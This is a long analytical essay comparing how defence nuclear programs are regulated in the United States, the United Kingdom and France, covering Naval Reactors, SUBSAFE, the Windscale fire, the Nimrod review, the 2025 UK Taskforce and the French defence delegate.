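Forty years after the *Thresher* sank, the naval programs became a model for NASA. On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had struck the wing at launch, and managers had decided the strike was not a danger before engineers finished analysing it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam and compared the agency with three bodies that handle dangerous technology well, including Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE.

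NASA was already studying the Navy's methods. Its *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), on SUBSAFE, appeared about six weeks before the Columbia accident. NASA staff visited Naval Reactors in January 2003 and afterwards, according to the *NNBE Progress Report* (2003).

The accident investigators' most important point was that NASA and the naval programs differed in who could relax a safety requirement. At NASA, the shuttle program's managers controlled both the engineering and the safety work while also worrying about cost and schedule. In the naval programs, a separate technical authority owned the requirements and had to approve any exception. SUBSAFE also required approval from the office that checked compliance.

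They also admired how Naval Reactors treated disagreement. Its leaders asked for minority opinions, and if nobody offered one, managers had to examine the decision critically themselves. Engineers sent their recommendations in formal, reviewed letters, while NASA often relied on slides. Since 1996 Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the 1986 loss of the shuttle *Challenger*, an accident NASA had not used to train its new engineers or future managers.

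A House hearing later examined the organisations the investigators had cited as models, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*. Admiral Frank Bowman, then director of Naval Reactors, was among the witnesses.

These findings support the case for separating safety decisions from schedule and budget, but at Naval Reactors that separation is internal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board specifically praised the program for making safety the job of its technical authority rather than of a separate organisation that only oversees. Someone could fairly cite the same chapter against relying on a separate oversight body like the Board.

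The comparison also has a weakness, because the investigators picked organisations that had already succeeded and looked for what they had in common. This method cannot show how many other organisations had formal letters, long training and strong technical authorities but still failed.

### The outside review of 1991

An earlier report on the program, GAO's Analysis of Alleged Health and Safety Violations|GAO (1980), examined 17 allegations that two former instructors at the training reactor in Windsor, Connecticut, made about matters such as leaking valves and asbestos dust.

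A much broader review, finished in 1991, followed allegations about the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory. A House subcommittee chairman asked for it partly because the program had so little outside oversight.

GAO spent more than a year on the work. It wrote to over 4,000 employees and subcontractors at Knolls, inviting anyone with information to call an office in Albany in the evenings or at weekends. Its nuclear engineer reviewed the designs of the training reactors. Its safety manager took 57 air samples, none of which contained a significant amount of asbestos. The program gave the auditors full access to its information, including thousands of classified documents.

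GAO found no basis for the allegations of unsafe conditions and made no recommendations. In testimony that April, GAO contrasted Naval Reactors with the many DOE problems it had reported before and called the program "a positive program in DOE".

The auditors found one serious lapse. For three months in 1986, Navy personnel removing asbestos at a Knolls site breathed air containing more asbestos than federal limits allowed. A board of five people from Naval Reactors itself investigated and blamed basic weaknesses in how Knolls planned and controlled the work. Asbestos was outside the program's specialty, and Knolls had not been treating it as strictly as radiation.

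GAO did not examine ships at sea, where most of the reactors are, and its review is now 35 years old. Its later work on the program seems to have dealt mainly with costs and waste. In May 2026 GAO reported on the cleanup of four contaminated sites, one in Idaho, one in Pennsylvania and two in New York. The contamination shows that the program's early handling of waste was much less careful than its handling of reactors, although some of the contamination came from AEC plutonium research at Knolls in the early 1950s.

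### Secrecy, cheating and false tests

Secrecy makes the program hard for outsiders to judge. Much of the information about naval propulsion is withheld from the public even when it is unclassified. In 1991 GAO auditors identified 11 classified documents that they thought should not be secret, and the program's own classifiers agreed about six. One classified report described an employee who got a mild shock from a vending machine. GAO concluded that officials were overcautious rather than hiding problems, but that the secrecy had fed public mistrust.

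Many of the people best able to judge the program come from it. The American Nuclear Society's admiring *Access anywhere, anytime* describes how naval staff have moved into civilian plants and regulatory jobs for decades. Their knowledge is useful, but a reviewer trained in Rickover's system may share its blind spots.

Rickover's conduct also raised a question about his independence from contractors. In 1985 the Navy censured him for accepting gifts worth more than $60,000 from General Dynamics, whose submarine construction he had supervised.

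Two cases of cheating show how the system can miss dishonesty. In 2007 sailors on the submarine USS *Hampton* skipped required checks of the reactor's water chemistry and falsified the records. An inspection caught them, and the Navy removed the captain. A worse case emerged in 2014, when a sailor reported that colleagues at the training site in Charleston, South Carolina, were sharing answers to a qualification examination for reactor supervisors. The Navy found that the cheating had gone on for at least seven years and moved to expel at least 34 sailors. The site's many inspectors and examiners had not noticed the cheating, though nobody has linked it to an accident.

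The steel case concerned submarine hulls, so it reflects on SUBSAFE more than on Naval Reactors. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at the Bradken foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for at least 240 batches of steel, about half of what the foundry cast for Navy submarines. She pleaded guilty in 2021. Prosecutors did not claim that any hull had failed. SUBSAFE depends on written proof, and auditors who do not repeat the tests cannot tell a forged certificate from a genuine one.

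An outside regulator might have missed all of this too, since civilian regulators also rely heavily on documents that companies give them. But an outsider could add a motive to look for fraud that would embarrass the program, and a duty to publish what it found.

### Whether self-regulation deserves the credit

The naval program's record of no accidents is impressive, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. American commercial reactors have had one accident that melted a large part of a core, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in very roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the same rate, naval reactors would have 1.5 such accidents on average in 7,500 reactor-years, with a better than one in five chance of having none. Naval reactors are also easier to cool because they are smaller. The record is therefore consistent with a program that is much safer than the licensed industry, or with one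 that is about equally safe and somewhat lucky. The low releases and doses are better evidence of good management because they are measured every year.

Other government programs supervised themselves in the same period with much worse results. The AEC and DOE ran the weapons plants with similar secrecy and sometimes with the same contractors. General Electric, for example, operated Knolls and, until the mid-1960s, Hanford. In January 1961 one of the Army's small reactors, SL-1, exploded and killed three men at the government testing station in Idaho where the Navy trained its crews. Its design allowed a single control rod, pulled out too far by hand, to set off a runaway reaction.

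All these programs regulated themselves, so self-regulation alone cannot explain why Naval Reactors did better. The programs differed in their organisation. At Naval Reactors, Rickover stayed for three decades, chose his people, and had enough support in Congress to resist admirals who wanted him gone. His successors inherited a protected position.

They also had an unusually manageable job. Naval Reactors works mainly with one type of reactor for one customer, so it can apply each lesson across the fleet. That is easier than running a weapons complex that handles plutonium in dozens of forms in ageing buildings. Naval Reactors is also well funded. The Department of Energy (2025) requested $2.346 billion for its side of the program in fiscal 2026, apart from what the Navy spends. According to GAO's *Nuclear-Powered Ships* (1992), a day of nuclear labour at the Puget Sound shipyard in 1991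 cost 25 percent more than a day of other labour, and its overhead was about 60 percent higher. The extra money paid for specially trained workers and more support.

The Navy also has strong reasons to be careful. Its crews sleep near the reactors, and its ships visit ports in dozens of countries that could turn them away after an accident. Few government programs suffer so directly from their own mistakes. At weapons plants, much of the harm from poor practice fell on neighbours who did not know about it, or showed up decades later as cleanup costs.

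The evidence supports only the conclusion that Naval Reactors regulated itself well under favourable conditions. Its record does not justify exempting another program from outside oversight unless that program can show the same technical authority, training, reporting and funding. It would also be a mistake to assume that a new regulator would make naval reactors safer, because an outsider with less knowledge could slow repairs or encourage engineers to aim for compliance instead of safety.

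A more modest reform would leave Naval Reactors in charge and give an outside body the right to inspect it and publish unclassified findings. The program already invites the NRC to review designs, and it opened its files to GAO in 1991 without evident harm to security. The United Kingdom has a separate defence regulator for the reactors on its nuclear submarines. Regular inspection would matter most if the American program began to decline, because the public would currently have to learn of the decline from reports that the director approves.

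## Defence nuclear regulation in the United Kingdom

In Britain, an outside regulator licenses the factories that make nuclear warheads, which has never happened in the United States. A regulator inside the Ministry of Defence oversees submarine reactors and the Scottish base where submarines load their warheads. A reactor fire in 1957 led to the licensing law, and the loss of an aircraft in 2006 led to changes in the ministry's own regulators.

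### The Windscale fire

The two Windscale reactors, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for British bombs. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, a state body, ran them and supervised their safety itself. Neutrons gradually knocked carbon atoms in the reactors' graphite cores out of place, which stored energy in the graphite. From time to time the operators heated the core gently to release this energy. On October 8, 1957, they thought a release was dying away too early and heated the core a second time. Some of the fuel caught fire, and the operators did not discover it until October 10. They put it out the next day by flooding the core with water and shutting off the air.

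Radioactive iodine drifted over the surrounding farms, and the authorities banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles. Nobody died at the time. Later estimates, based on calculated doses rather than identified patients, put the eventual toll at between 100 and 240 cancers.

Sir William Penney led the inquiry and finished it in under two weeks. He was an insider who ran the bomb laboratory at Aldermaston and sat on the Authority's board, but his report was severe. It found that the second heating was the main cause, that the thermometers were in the wrong places to measure the hottest parts of the core during a release, that the operators had no proper manual for the procedure, and that responsibilities within the Authority were unclear.

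The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, refused to publish the full report. He was trying to persuade the United States to share nuclear weapons secrets again, and feared that Congress would balk if it read how the British had run their reactor. In November the government issued a shorter account, which admitted some weaknesses in organisation and instruments but mainly gave the public the impression that the staff had made mistakes. The full report came out in January 1988, under the rule that opened most government papers after 30 years. The government had also kept quiet about the release of polonium-210, a highly toxic material that the reactors made for bomb triggers. The release became widely known only in the early 1980s.

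The Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959 required nuclear reactors to be licensed and led to a new inspectorate, a forerunner of today's regulator. But it exempted government departments and the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, the site of the 1957 fire. Most of Windscale was licensed only in 1971, when a state-owned company took it over. The warhead factories at Aldermaston and Burghfield, west of London, were not licensed until 1997, after the government had contracted out their operation.

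### Two regulators

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a public corporation since 2014, licenses civil nuclear sites and the defence sites that companies run. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR), part of the Ministry of Defence, issues "authorisations", which resemble licences, for nuclear work that the law exempts from licensing.

| Site or activity | Work | Operator | Main nuclear safety regulator |
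|---|---|---|---|
| Aldermaston and Burghfield | Making and assembling warheads | AWE, a company the ministry owns | ONR |
| Devonport dockyard | Refitting and refuelling submarines | Babcock | ONR, with DNSR for the reactors |
| Rosyth dockyard | Dismantling old submarines | Babcock | ONR |
| Barrow | Building submarines | BAE Systems | ONR, with DNSR for the reactors |
| Derby | Making reactor fuel | Rolls-Royce | ONR |
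| Clyde naval base (Faslane and Coulport) | Berthing submarines, storing and loading warheads | Royal Navy, with contractors | DNSR |
| Vulcan, in northern Scotland | Testing submarine reactors, until 2015 | Rolls-Royce, for the ministry | DNSR |
| Submarines at sea | Running reactors | Royal Navy | DNSR |

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, commissioned by the government, found that the boundary could leave two parts of one site with different regulators and possibly different standards. Operators often have to satisfy both regimes for the same piece of equipment, according to *The Nuclear Regulation Bill*, an analysis by the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers.

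The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to each site licence, one of which lets it order the operator to shut down any plant or process. ONR does not assess the design of warheads or submarine reactors, which is the Ministry of Defence's responsibility.

The British record is the best available evidence on whether a licensing regulator can cope with a weapons plant, a question the American trial of the 1990s left out. ONR and its predecessor have licensed Aldermaston and Burghfield for nearly 30 years, and Britain has kept nuclear-armed submarines on patrol throughout. In 2012, AWE found corrosion in the steel frame of an Aldermaston building where it made uranium components, and it stopped work there. ONR served a legal notice requiring the company to correct its inspection and maintenance. The courts also fined AWE £200,000 in 2013 for a fire at Burghfield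 that injured a worker, and £1 million in 2018 for an electrical accident that nearly killed or injured someone.

Regulation has also had drawbacks. Devonport stopped removing fuel from retired submarines in 2004 because its facilities no longer met the regulator's standards. In 2019 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, counted 20 retired submarines, nine of them still holding fuel. Removing the fuel in substandard facilities would have been risky, but stopping meant keeping ageing submarines afloat with fuel inside for many more years. The auditors mainly blamed the ministry's repeated delays in paying for better facilities.

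A new warhead assembly building at Burghfield shows how hard it is to divide the blame for delays and rising costs. By 2020 it was about six years late, and its cost had risen from £734 million to £1.8 billion. The National Audit Office found that the ministry's contractors had started building before the design was mature and had not understood early enough what the regulators would require. Meanwhile, ONR had to choose whether to let assembly continue in the old buildings, the kind of choice that critics of licensing had predicted for the United States. It let the work continue while the operator made improvements.

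### Crown exemptions and Crown censure

In British law, "the Crown" includes government departments and the armed forces. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 does not bind the Crown, so the Navy needs no licence for its Clyde base. The Act separately exempts reactors in vehicles and ships, so a submarine's reactor needs no licence even when the submarine is in a private company's dock.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 binds the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence must protect its workers and the public as any other employer must. However, inspectors cannot prosecute the ministry or serve it with a legally binding notice. They can issue "Crown notices", which resemble binding notices but depend on the ministry to comply voluntarily. Individual officials and members of the armed forces can still be prosecuted.

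The regulator can impose a Crown censure where it would normally prosecute, provided it has enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction. It presents its case to senior officials at a formal meeting and publishes the censure afterwards. The department pays no fine and gets no criminal record. In 2018 the Health and Safety Executive, the general workplace regulator, censured the ministry over three army reservists who died after a march in hot weather in Wales. The ministry's best-known censures concern training and diving deaths rather than nuclear work.

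The usual defence of this system is that a fine would only move taxpayers' money from one government account to another. The same has been true of AWE since the ministry took full ownership in 2021, yet AWE can be prosecuted because it is a company. Apart from any fine, a trial provides evidence given under oath and a decision on who was at fault by a judge who does not work for the government. A censure records only the regulator's opinion, though it may embarrass a minister.

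For exempt work, the ministry's policy is to achieve outcomes that are, "so far as practicable, at least as good as those required by ...", as quoted by the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce. DNSR's conditions closely follow ONR's. But no court enforces the policy, so compliance depends heavily on how independent the ministry's own regulators are.

### Nimrod and Haddon-Cave

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked or overflowed onto a very hot air duct. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why nobody had dealt with the hazard, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

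The aircraft had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. BAE Systems prepared it between 2001 and 2005, and it should have identified the danger. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, without making this clear to the ministry. The ministry also paid another company, QinetiQ, as an independent adviser, but it approved the work without checking it properly.

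Haddon-Cave traced the deeper causes to years of cuts and reorganisation, during which senior officers paid more attention to budgets and efficiency targets than to airworthiness. He drew close parallels with the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*. His main remedy was an airworthiness authority separate from the people who bought and flew the aircraft.

The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. In 2015 it extended the principle to the rest of defence by creating the Defence Safety Authority, which brought together accident investigators and the regulators for aviation, ships, land equipment, explosives, fire and nuclear safety. DNSR's predecessors had reviewed naval reactors long before this, but the reform gave DNSR a chief from outside the line of command for submarines and weapons. The Defence Safety Authority's director general holds a charter from the defence secretary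 and can take concerns directly to ministers. Its regulators can set rules, audit units, demand improvements and prohibit unsafe activities. DNSR can also refuse or withdraw an authorisation.

On paper DNSR is thus stronger than the American Board, and it has an internal regulator's usual advantages in dealing with secrecy. But its powers come from a charter and letters of delegation, which a defence secretary could presumably change without asking Parliament. If DNSR ever wanted to stop a patrol, the secretary would also decide the final appeal, despite being responsible for keeping a nuclear-armed submarine at sea at all times.

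DNSR's staffing is a more immediate weakness. In an interim report, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) called the regulator "under resourced". In its final review, the taskforce said that DNSR's heavy reliance on contractors undermined its oversight and led it to repeat operators' technical work and focus less on whether they were complying with their authorisations. QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod case shows that a contractor hired to carry out checks may not do them.

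### Ten years of reports, then silence

For about a decade, the ministry published the annual reports of its nuclear regulator, DNSR, making at least some of the regulator's views public. The reports repeatedly listed the shortage of qualified nuclear engineers among the main risks to the program. They showed that DNSR was willing to tell its superiors unwelcome things, but that doing so did not quickly solve the problem.

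The last report published this way covered 2014–15. In 2017 the ministry confirmed that it would no longer publish them, citing national security, and it doesn't appear to have resumed. An adversary might well learn something from a frank list of a submarine program's weaknesses, but the ministry had published edited versions for years without evident harm. Since publication stopped, the public has had little basis for judging DNSR except incidents that come to light in other ways.

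#### Vulcan

One of these happened at Vulcan, where the ministry ran a test reactor like those in its newer submarines. It ran this reactor harder than the ones at sea and kept it ahead of them in use, so that any fault would show up on land first. In January 2012, staff detected low levels of radioactivity in the cooling water. The probable cause was a microscopic hole in the metal around the fuel. Staff shut the reactor down for tests and restarted it that November.

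The ministry told DNSR, but it did not tell the Scottish Environment Protection Agency, which monitors radioactive discharges, until that September, and it asked the agency to limit the information to a few people who needed to know. Scottish ministers and Parliament learned of it only on March 6, 2014, when the defence secretary, Philip Hammond, announced that the Navy would refuel HMS *Vanguard*, its oldest missile submarine, as a precaution. He put the cost at about £120 million. The submarine returned to service in 2023, after a refit lasting more than seven years.

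Hammond said that the fault had posed no danger and that the site's discharges had not measurably changed. But the environment agency's figures showed that the site's emissions of radioactive gas had risen, though they remained within the agreed limits.

Nothing in the public record suggests that DNSR mishandled the engineering. The test reactor served its purpose, and the ministry acted on the warning. But the ministry did not disclose the fault, and DNSR could not or did not correct that. The whole missile submarine force depended on the affected design, so the government had a plausible reason for secrecy at first. It is harder to see why that reason held for two years and then ceased to apply when the government needed money for the refuelling.

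#### Coulport

The Navy stores its warheads at Coulport, on Loch Long, and loads them onto submarines there. Old pipes at the site burst in 2010, twice in 2019 and twice in 2021. In August 2019, water from one of these bursts picked up small amounts of tritium in an area where technicians work on warheads, then ran through an open drain into the loch. The environment agency considered the radioactivity far too low to harm anyone.

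The agency was more concerned about maintenance. According to its files, up to half of the components in that part of the site had outlived their design life, and poor maintenance had led to the release. In 2020, the Navy promised 23 improvements. After the bursts of 2021, inspectors found that progress had been slow and the base still had gaps in how it managed old equipment.

The ministry's exemption also covers radioactive waste, so the agency supervises the base under an agreement with the ministry. It could press for repairs but had no permit to enforce. DNSR had the power to act, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

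The public found out in August 2025, when the news site *The Ferret* and *The Guardian* reported on the files, which journalists had spent six years trying to get. The agency had withheld most of them on grounds of national security, with the ministry's encouragement. Scotland's information commissioner ordered their release after concluding that releasing many of them would threaten reputations rather than security. The leak would probably still be secret if DNSR had been the only overseer, because the release depended on the agency being outside the ministry, coming under a different freedom of information law and having kept its own records.

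### The Taskforce of 2025

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, set up the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce in early 2025, mainly because British nuclear projects were slow and expensive. John Fingleton, an economist who had run the competition regulator, led it. The taskforce's final report that November made 47 recommendations for civil and defence nuclear work.

The Taskforce counted nine bodies that could authorise defence nuclear activities, none of which oversaw the whole program. Each judged the risks within its own remit, so an operator might spend heavily to reduce a small danger at one site while a delay increased the danger at another. The submarines waiting at Devonport to have their fuel removed show how this can happen. The Taskforce also argued that safety cases had become too long for the people running a plant to use, partly because operators and regulators both paid consultants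 to work on them. Haddon-Cave made much the same complaint in 2009 and wanted safety cases to be short and written by the people who understood the equipment.

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's main structural proposal for defence was to merge the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator into the Office for Nuclear Regulation, with a separate "defence enclave" for secret work. It also proposed a Commission for Nuclear Regulation to settle disputes between regulators. The Commission should hear evidence in public, the Taskforce said, subject to national security.

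The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations. Its *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026) promised a single regulatory framework for civil and defence work, with a "firewall" for critical national security. Final plans for the merger were due by autumn 2026, the Commission would start work by summer 2028, and the merger would be complete by the end of 2028. However, Starmer's foreword promised to implement everything by the end of 2027.

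The merger could be the biggest gain in regulatory independence for submarine reactors and the Clyde base since Britain began building nuclear submarines. Their regulator would no longer work for the ministry that operates them, and DNSR's small staff would join a much larger organisation. But if the firewall leaves the defence inspectors with their own rules, managers and secrecy, the merger may change little more than their employer. The merger would not by itself end the Crown's immunity from prosecution, because Parliament would have to amend the law to do that.

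Other parts of the plan have the opposite effect. The government will give ONR a duty to consider national security, climate and economic growth, which the UK government's *Chancellor letter to nuclear regulators and industry* calls "an explicit secondary mandate". Responsibility for ONR also moved from the Department for Work and Pensions to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero on August 1, 2026, as ONR (2026) announced in July. The energy department wants new reactors built. These changes give ONR a little of the promotional role that Congress kept away from the American safety regulator in 1974. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, however, ONR will not own or operate anything, and safety remains its primary purpose.

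The Ministry of Defence would also oversee risk across all defence nuclear work, with mechanisms for an "ultimate decision-maker". This could prevent the kind of deadlock that left fuel in old submarines. It could also let the ministry accept a greater risk to the neighbours of one site to benefit the whole program, as DOE did at PF-4. As a safeguard, the regulator would remain outside that structure and could presumably still refuse to allow this.

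Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), by Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex, objects that the Taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power and weapons as given and asserted, without letting readers check the evidence, that current practice was too cautious. Stirling and Johnstone oppose the government's nuclear policy more generally, but their second objection doesn't depend on that. As one concrete example of excessive caution, the government cites ONR's target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for public exposure from a nuclear site, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources. That target may well be too strict, but it is little evidence that submarine bases and warhead stores, whose records are mostly secret, are also too cautious. The pipes at Coulport suggest that some of them are not.

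### Progress by late 2026

The easiest changes came first. The government wanted ONR to act as lead regulator on large projects from the end of March 2026, working with DNSR, the environment agencies and others. ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) describes how it brought the heads of these bodies together. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that ONR has since issued new guidance on safety cases. According to UA.News' *Ministry of Defence begins implementing Fingleton Review recommendations*, the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, told the Commons that his ministry had begun to carry out the review's recommendations without waiting for new laws, though the article's only example is a contract with industry.

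The merger had not happened by early September, when ONR still described it as a government commitment (Innovation News Network, *Reforming nuclear regulation*, 2026). A planned Nuclear Regulation Bill would give it legal force, but in June an energy minister, Michael Shanks, said only that the Bill would come "when Parliamentary time allows" (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Power*, 2026). At the end of September, the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations (Wangmo, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, 2026).

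Even a prompt merger would not end the shortage of experts. The Taskforce found too few in both civil and defence work, and the Environment Agency, which covers England, told the government in September that finding enough would be critical to the reforms. ONR and DNSR recruit from the same small group of nuclear engineers as the companies and naval programs they regulate. Combining the two regulators would let them share specialists who have the clearances to cross the firewall.

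## Defence nuclear regulation in France

A single official, the delegate for nuclear safety and radiation protection for defence activities (DSND), oversees the safety of French military nuclear work and heads an authority called the ASND. The ASND has a name very similar to that of the independent civil regulator but differs from it in almost everything that affects independence. The delegate is an internal regulator, like the British DNSR.

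### The delegate and the civil authority

The atomic energy commission (CEA), a state body founded in 1945, designed France's nuclear weapons and its first reactors. At first it also supervised its own installations, according to ARCEA/GAENA's *Contrôle des activités nucléaires* (2025), a briefing by a CEA-linked association. In 2006 Parliament made the civil regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), independent of ministers. The law, Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2006-686 du 13 juin 2006 relative à la transparence* (2006), exempts defence work from all but its first two articles. It leaves the government to write rules that reconcile safety with "les exigences liées à la défense", the requirements of defence.

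| | Civil authority, under the 2006 law | Defence delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The president names three of five members, and the heads of the two chambers of Parliament one each | The president, by decree |
| Term | Six years, not renewable | Five years, renewable |
| Early removal | Only for incapacity, resignation, an incompatible job or a serious breach of duty | At the government's discretion |
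| Relation to ministers | Members may take no instructions from the government | Acts in the name of the armed forces minister |

The delegate comes under both the armed forces ministry and the ministry in charge of industry, according to *Sûreté nucléaire*, a page from Vie publique, the government's public information service.

The government has used its freedom to remove a delegate. It renewed one delegate's term in September 2008 but replaced him in May 2011, more than two years before the term was due to end. In *Question écrite n° 127808*, the Socialist deputy Bousquet (2012) asked the defence minister why, and whether the decision threatened the independence of the post. The question lapsed when her mandate ended. Michel Lesage asked it again in September 2012, in *Question écrite n° 4116*, and a government of his own party answered. The ministry replied that the delegate holds one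 of the senior posts that the government may fill and vacate as it likes, and that the five-year term was only theoretical. It gave no reason for the removal. The change may have had nothing to do with safety, but later delegates would know that they could lose their jobs over an unwelcome decision.

Ministers also have some control over the civil authority's work. Under the 2006 law, the government authorises the creation of a nuclear installation by decree, and ministers must approve the authority's technical rules. But the authority decides whether a finished installation may start up, and it publishes its opinions and decisions.

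### What the delegate may see and stop

The delegate has fewer problems with secrecy than the American Board. Inspectors need "Très secret" clearance, according to a CEA job advertisement, *Inspecteur(trice) en sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection à l'ASND H/F*. An order in the *Bulletin officiel des armées* requires operators of secret installations to keep their compliance records open to the delegate, tell him about hazardous changes before making them, and report incidents.

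He also has sole responsibility for nuclear safety and radiation protection at defence installations, as the government explained in an amendment to a military spending bill (Assemblée nationale, *Amendement n° DN392*, 2018). His remit includes other equipment within the site perimeter, nuclear or not, which avoids the American dispute over access to non-nuclear buildings.

One other check on working conditions comes from the armed forces' own labour inspectors, who enforce the labour code's radiation rules separately from the delegate, according to the Bulletin officiel des armées' *Instruction n° 10692/DEF/CM/2 relative à la protection radiologique du personnel* (2008). Like the delegate, they work for the defence ministry.

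The delegate's power to stop work is clearest for equipment that the defence installation does not need in order to operate. The 2006 law gives him the state's usual environmental powers over this equipment, which elsewhere include suspending a plant that breaks the rules. For the nuclear work, operators send him their applications for authorisation and his staff examine them. But he exercises this control on behalf of the armed forces minister, according to a CEA job advertisement, *Chargé(e) d'affaires ASND "Transport" H/F*. He may be as strong as a licensing regulator when the minister supports him, but he would probably lose if he tried to close a warhead workshop against the minister's wishes.

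The advertisements also show a conflict of interest. The CEA recruits ASND inspectors through its own website, and the notice for the inspector's post names it as the parent organisation, yet it runs several of the most important sites that these inspectors visit. The inspectors work under the delegate's authority, and the CEA is one of the few places in France where a suitable engineer could have learned the job. Still, an inspector who hopes for a long career at the CEA has a reason to avoid making enemies there. The inspectors also have limited formal powers. They check records, visit installations and make recommendations to the delegate, who decides what to do with them.

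### Secret installations

The main legal category is the *installation nucléaire de base secrète* (INBS), or secret basic nuclear installation. It is a fenced area that contains at least one defence nuclear facility and needs special protection against proliferation, sabotage or the disclosure of secrets. The prime minister decides which areas qualify. The sites themselves are well known:

- Valduc, near Dijon, where the CEA makes and maintains warheads
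- much of Marcoule, in the Rhône valley, which made plutonium for weapons
- part of Cadarache, in Provence, where the CEA tests naval reactors
- part of the Tricastin complex at Pierrelatte, which enriched uranium for weapons
- the naval sites at Île Longue, Brest, Toulon and Cherbourg

The category covers only part of the defence program. Submarine reactors and warheads are classed separately as military nuclear systems, and the former Pacific test sites form another category. The delegate oversees all of them.

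When the defence work in a secret area ends, the prime minister can remove all or part of the area from that category, and the civil authority then registers the facilities and takes over their supervision. The authority did this at Tricastin for uranium storage yards in 2016 and for another group of storage buildings in 2018. Marcoule still has both defence and civil regimes, so neighbouring buildings there have different regulators.

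The change of regime affects local residents. The 2006 law lets anyone ask a civil operator for information about radiation risks and safety measures, and take a refusal to court. Local information commissions for civil sites, which include councillors, unions and environmental groups, can commission their own studies. Neighbours of a secret installation have a weaker information commission, usually chaired by the prefect, the state's local representative. It receives information about discharges, incidents and emergency plans as far as defence secrecy allows. Valduc has a more independent body called SEIVA, which has arranged its own measurements of tritium around the site. Off-site measurements can reveal a leak without any secret documents, but they give little indication of how close a workshop came to an accident.

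Workers have stronger formal protection than neighbours do. The labour code treats a secret installation like a civil one for radiation protection at work (extract published by the radiation protection society SFRP, 2022).

### The merger of January 2025

Until the end of 2024, the authorities that made nuclear safety decisions in France left most of the technical analysis to a separate public institute, the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN), which assessed operators' plans. Under a decree in the Bulletin officiel des armées (2016), IRSN gave technical support to both the defence delegate and the civil authority. Its defence safety service sent formal opinions to the ASND, according to a note on signing powers from IRSN (2019).

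Parliament abolished IRSN in *Loi n° 2024-450 du 21/05/24 relative à l'organisation de la gouvernance* (Journal officiel, 2024). The government wanted faster decisions as it prepared to build new reactors. According to an Assemblée nationale committee record, about 1,600 IRSN staff and 500 ASN staff would form a new authority, the ASNR; the CEA would take over the supply of workers' radiation badges, about 1.5 million a year; and the defence experts would move to the armed forces ministry. The ASNR opened on January 1, 2025, and oversees only civil work (ASNR, 2025).

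The merger put civil analysts and decision-makers in one independent body. IRSN's defence analysts moved to the defence ministry, which needs the submarines, and are now closer to the people whose work they analyse. IRSN was never fully detached from the state, and the defence ministry was among its supervisors, but it also had a large civil business and its own scientific reputation to protect.

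Before the law passed, the trade union CFDT objected in *Nouvelle tentative du Gouvernement pour réorganiser la sûreté nucléaire en France* that the bill did not guarantee separation between experts and operators in the defence sector, partly because some staff would go to the CEA. The union represented people whose jobs were at stake, but its point about separation still holds. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a civil liberties group, published an appeal (LDH, 2024) warning that experts on accidents and experts on sabotage at civil sites would end up in different organisations, although both study how a plant might fail.

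The ministry can reply that a delegate with his own experts does not have to compete with civil projects for their time. It is too early to say whether the quality of the advice has changed. Outsiders may never find out, because the advice is not public and IRSN's defence opinions were not either.

### What is known of the safety record

The best-known accidents on French nuclear submarines provide little evidence about how well the reactors were supervised, because they were not reactor accidents. In March 1994 a steam leak in a part of the propulsion system outside the reactor killed ten men aboard the *Émeraude*. In June 2020 a fire badly damaged the *Perle* in dry dock at Toulon, after the Navy had removed the nuclear fuel.

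From the early 1970s until 1996, the workers who fitted warheads to missiles at Île Longue wore no radiation badges because their managers considered the exposure negligible. The workers learned otherwise when a new type of warhead arrived. Some later developed cancers, and courts found the employer seriously at fault in several cases. The cause of one worker's cancer can rarely be proved, but the employer clearly failed to measure the doses. The delegate's post did not yet exist in its present form, so the case is evidence against the older system of self-regulation rather than against the delegate.

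In July 2008 a civil plant at Tricastin spilled a uranium solution. The checks that followed found uranium in the groundwater, which the spill did not fully explain, and attention turned to an old mound of waste from the military enrichment plant next door. The government then asked a national transparency committee to review groundwater around every nuclear site, including the secret ones.

Parliament has limited means to fill the gaps. A committee of inquiry can demand documents from the government, except secret ones that concern defence, foreign affairs or state security. An inquiry into nuclear safety and security complained in 2018 that officials had cited secrecy to withhold information even about civil plants.

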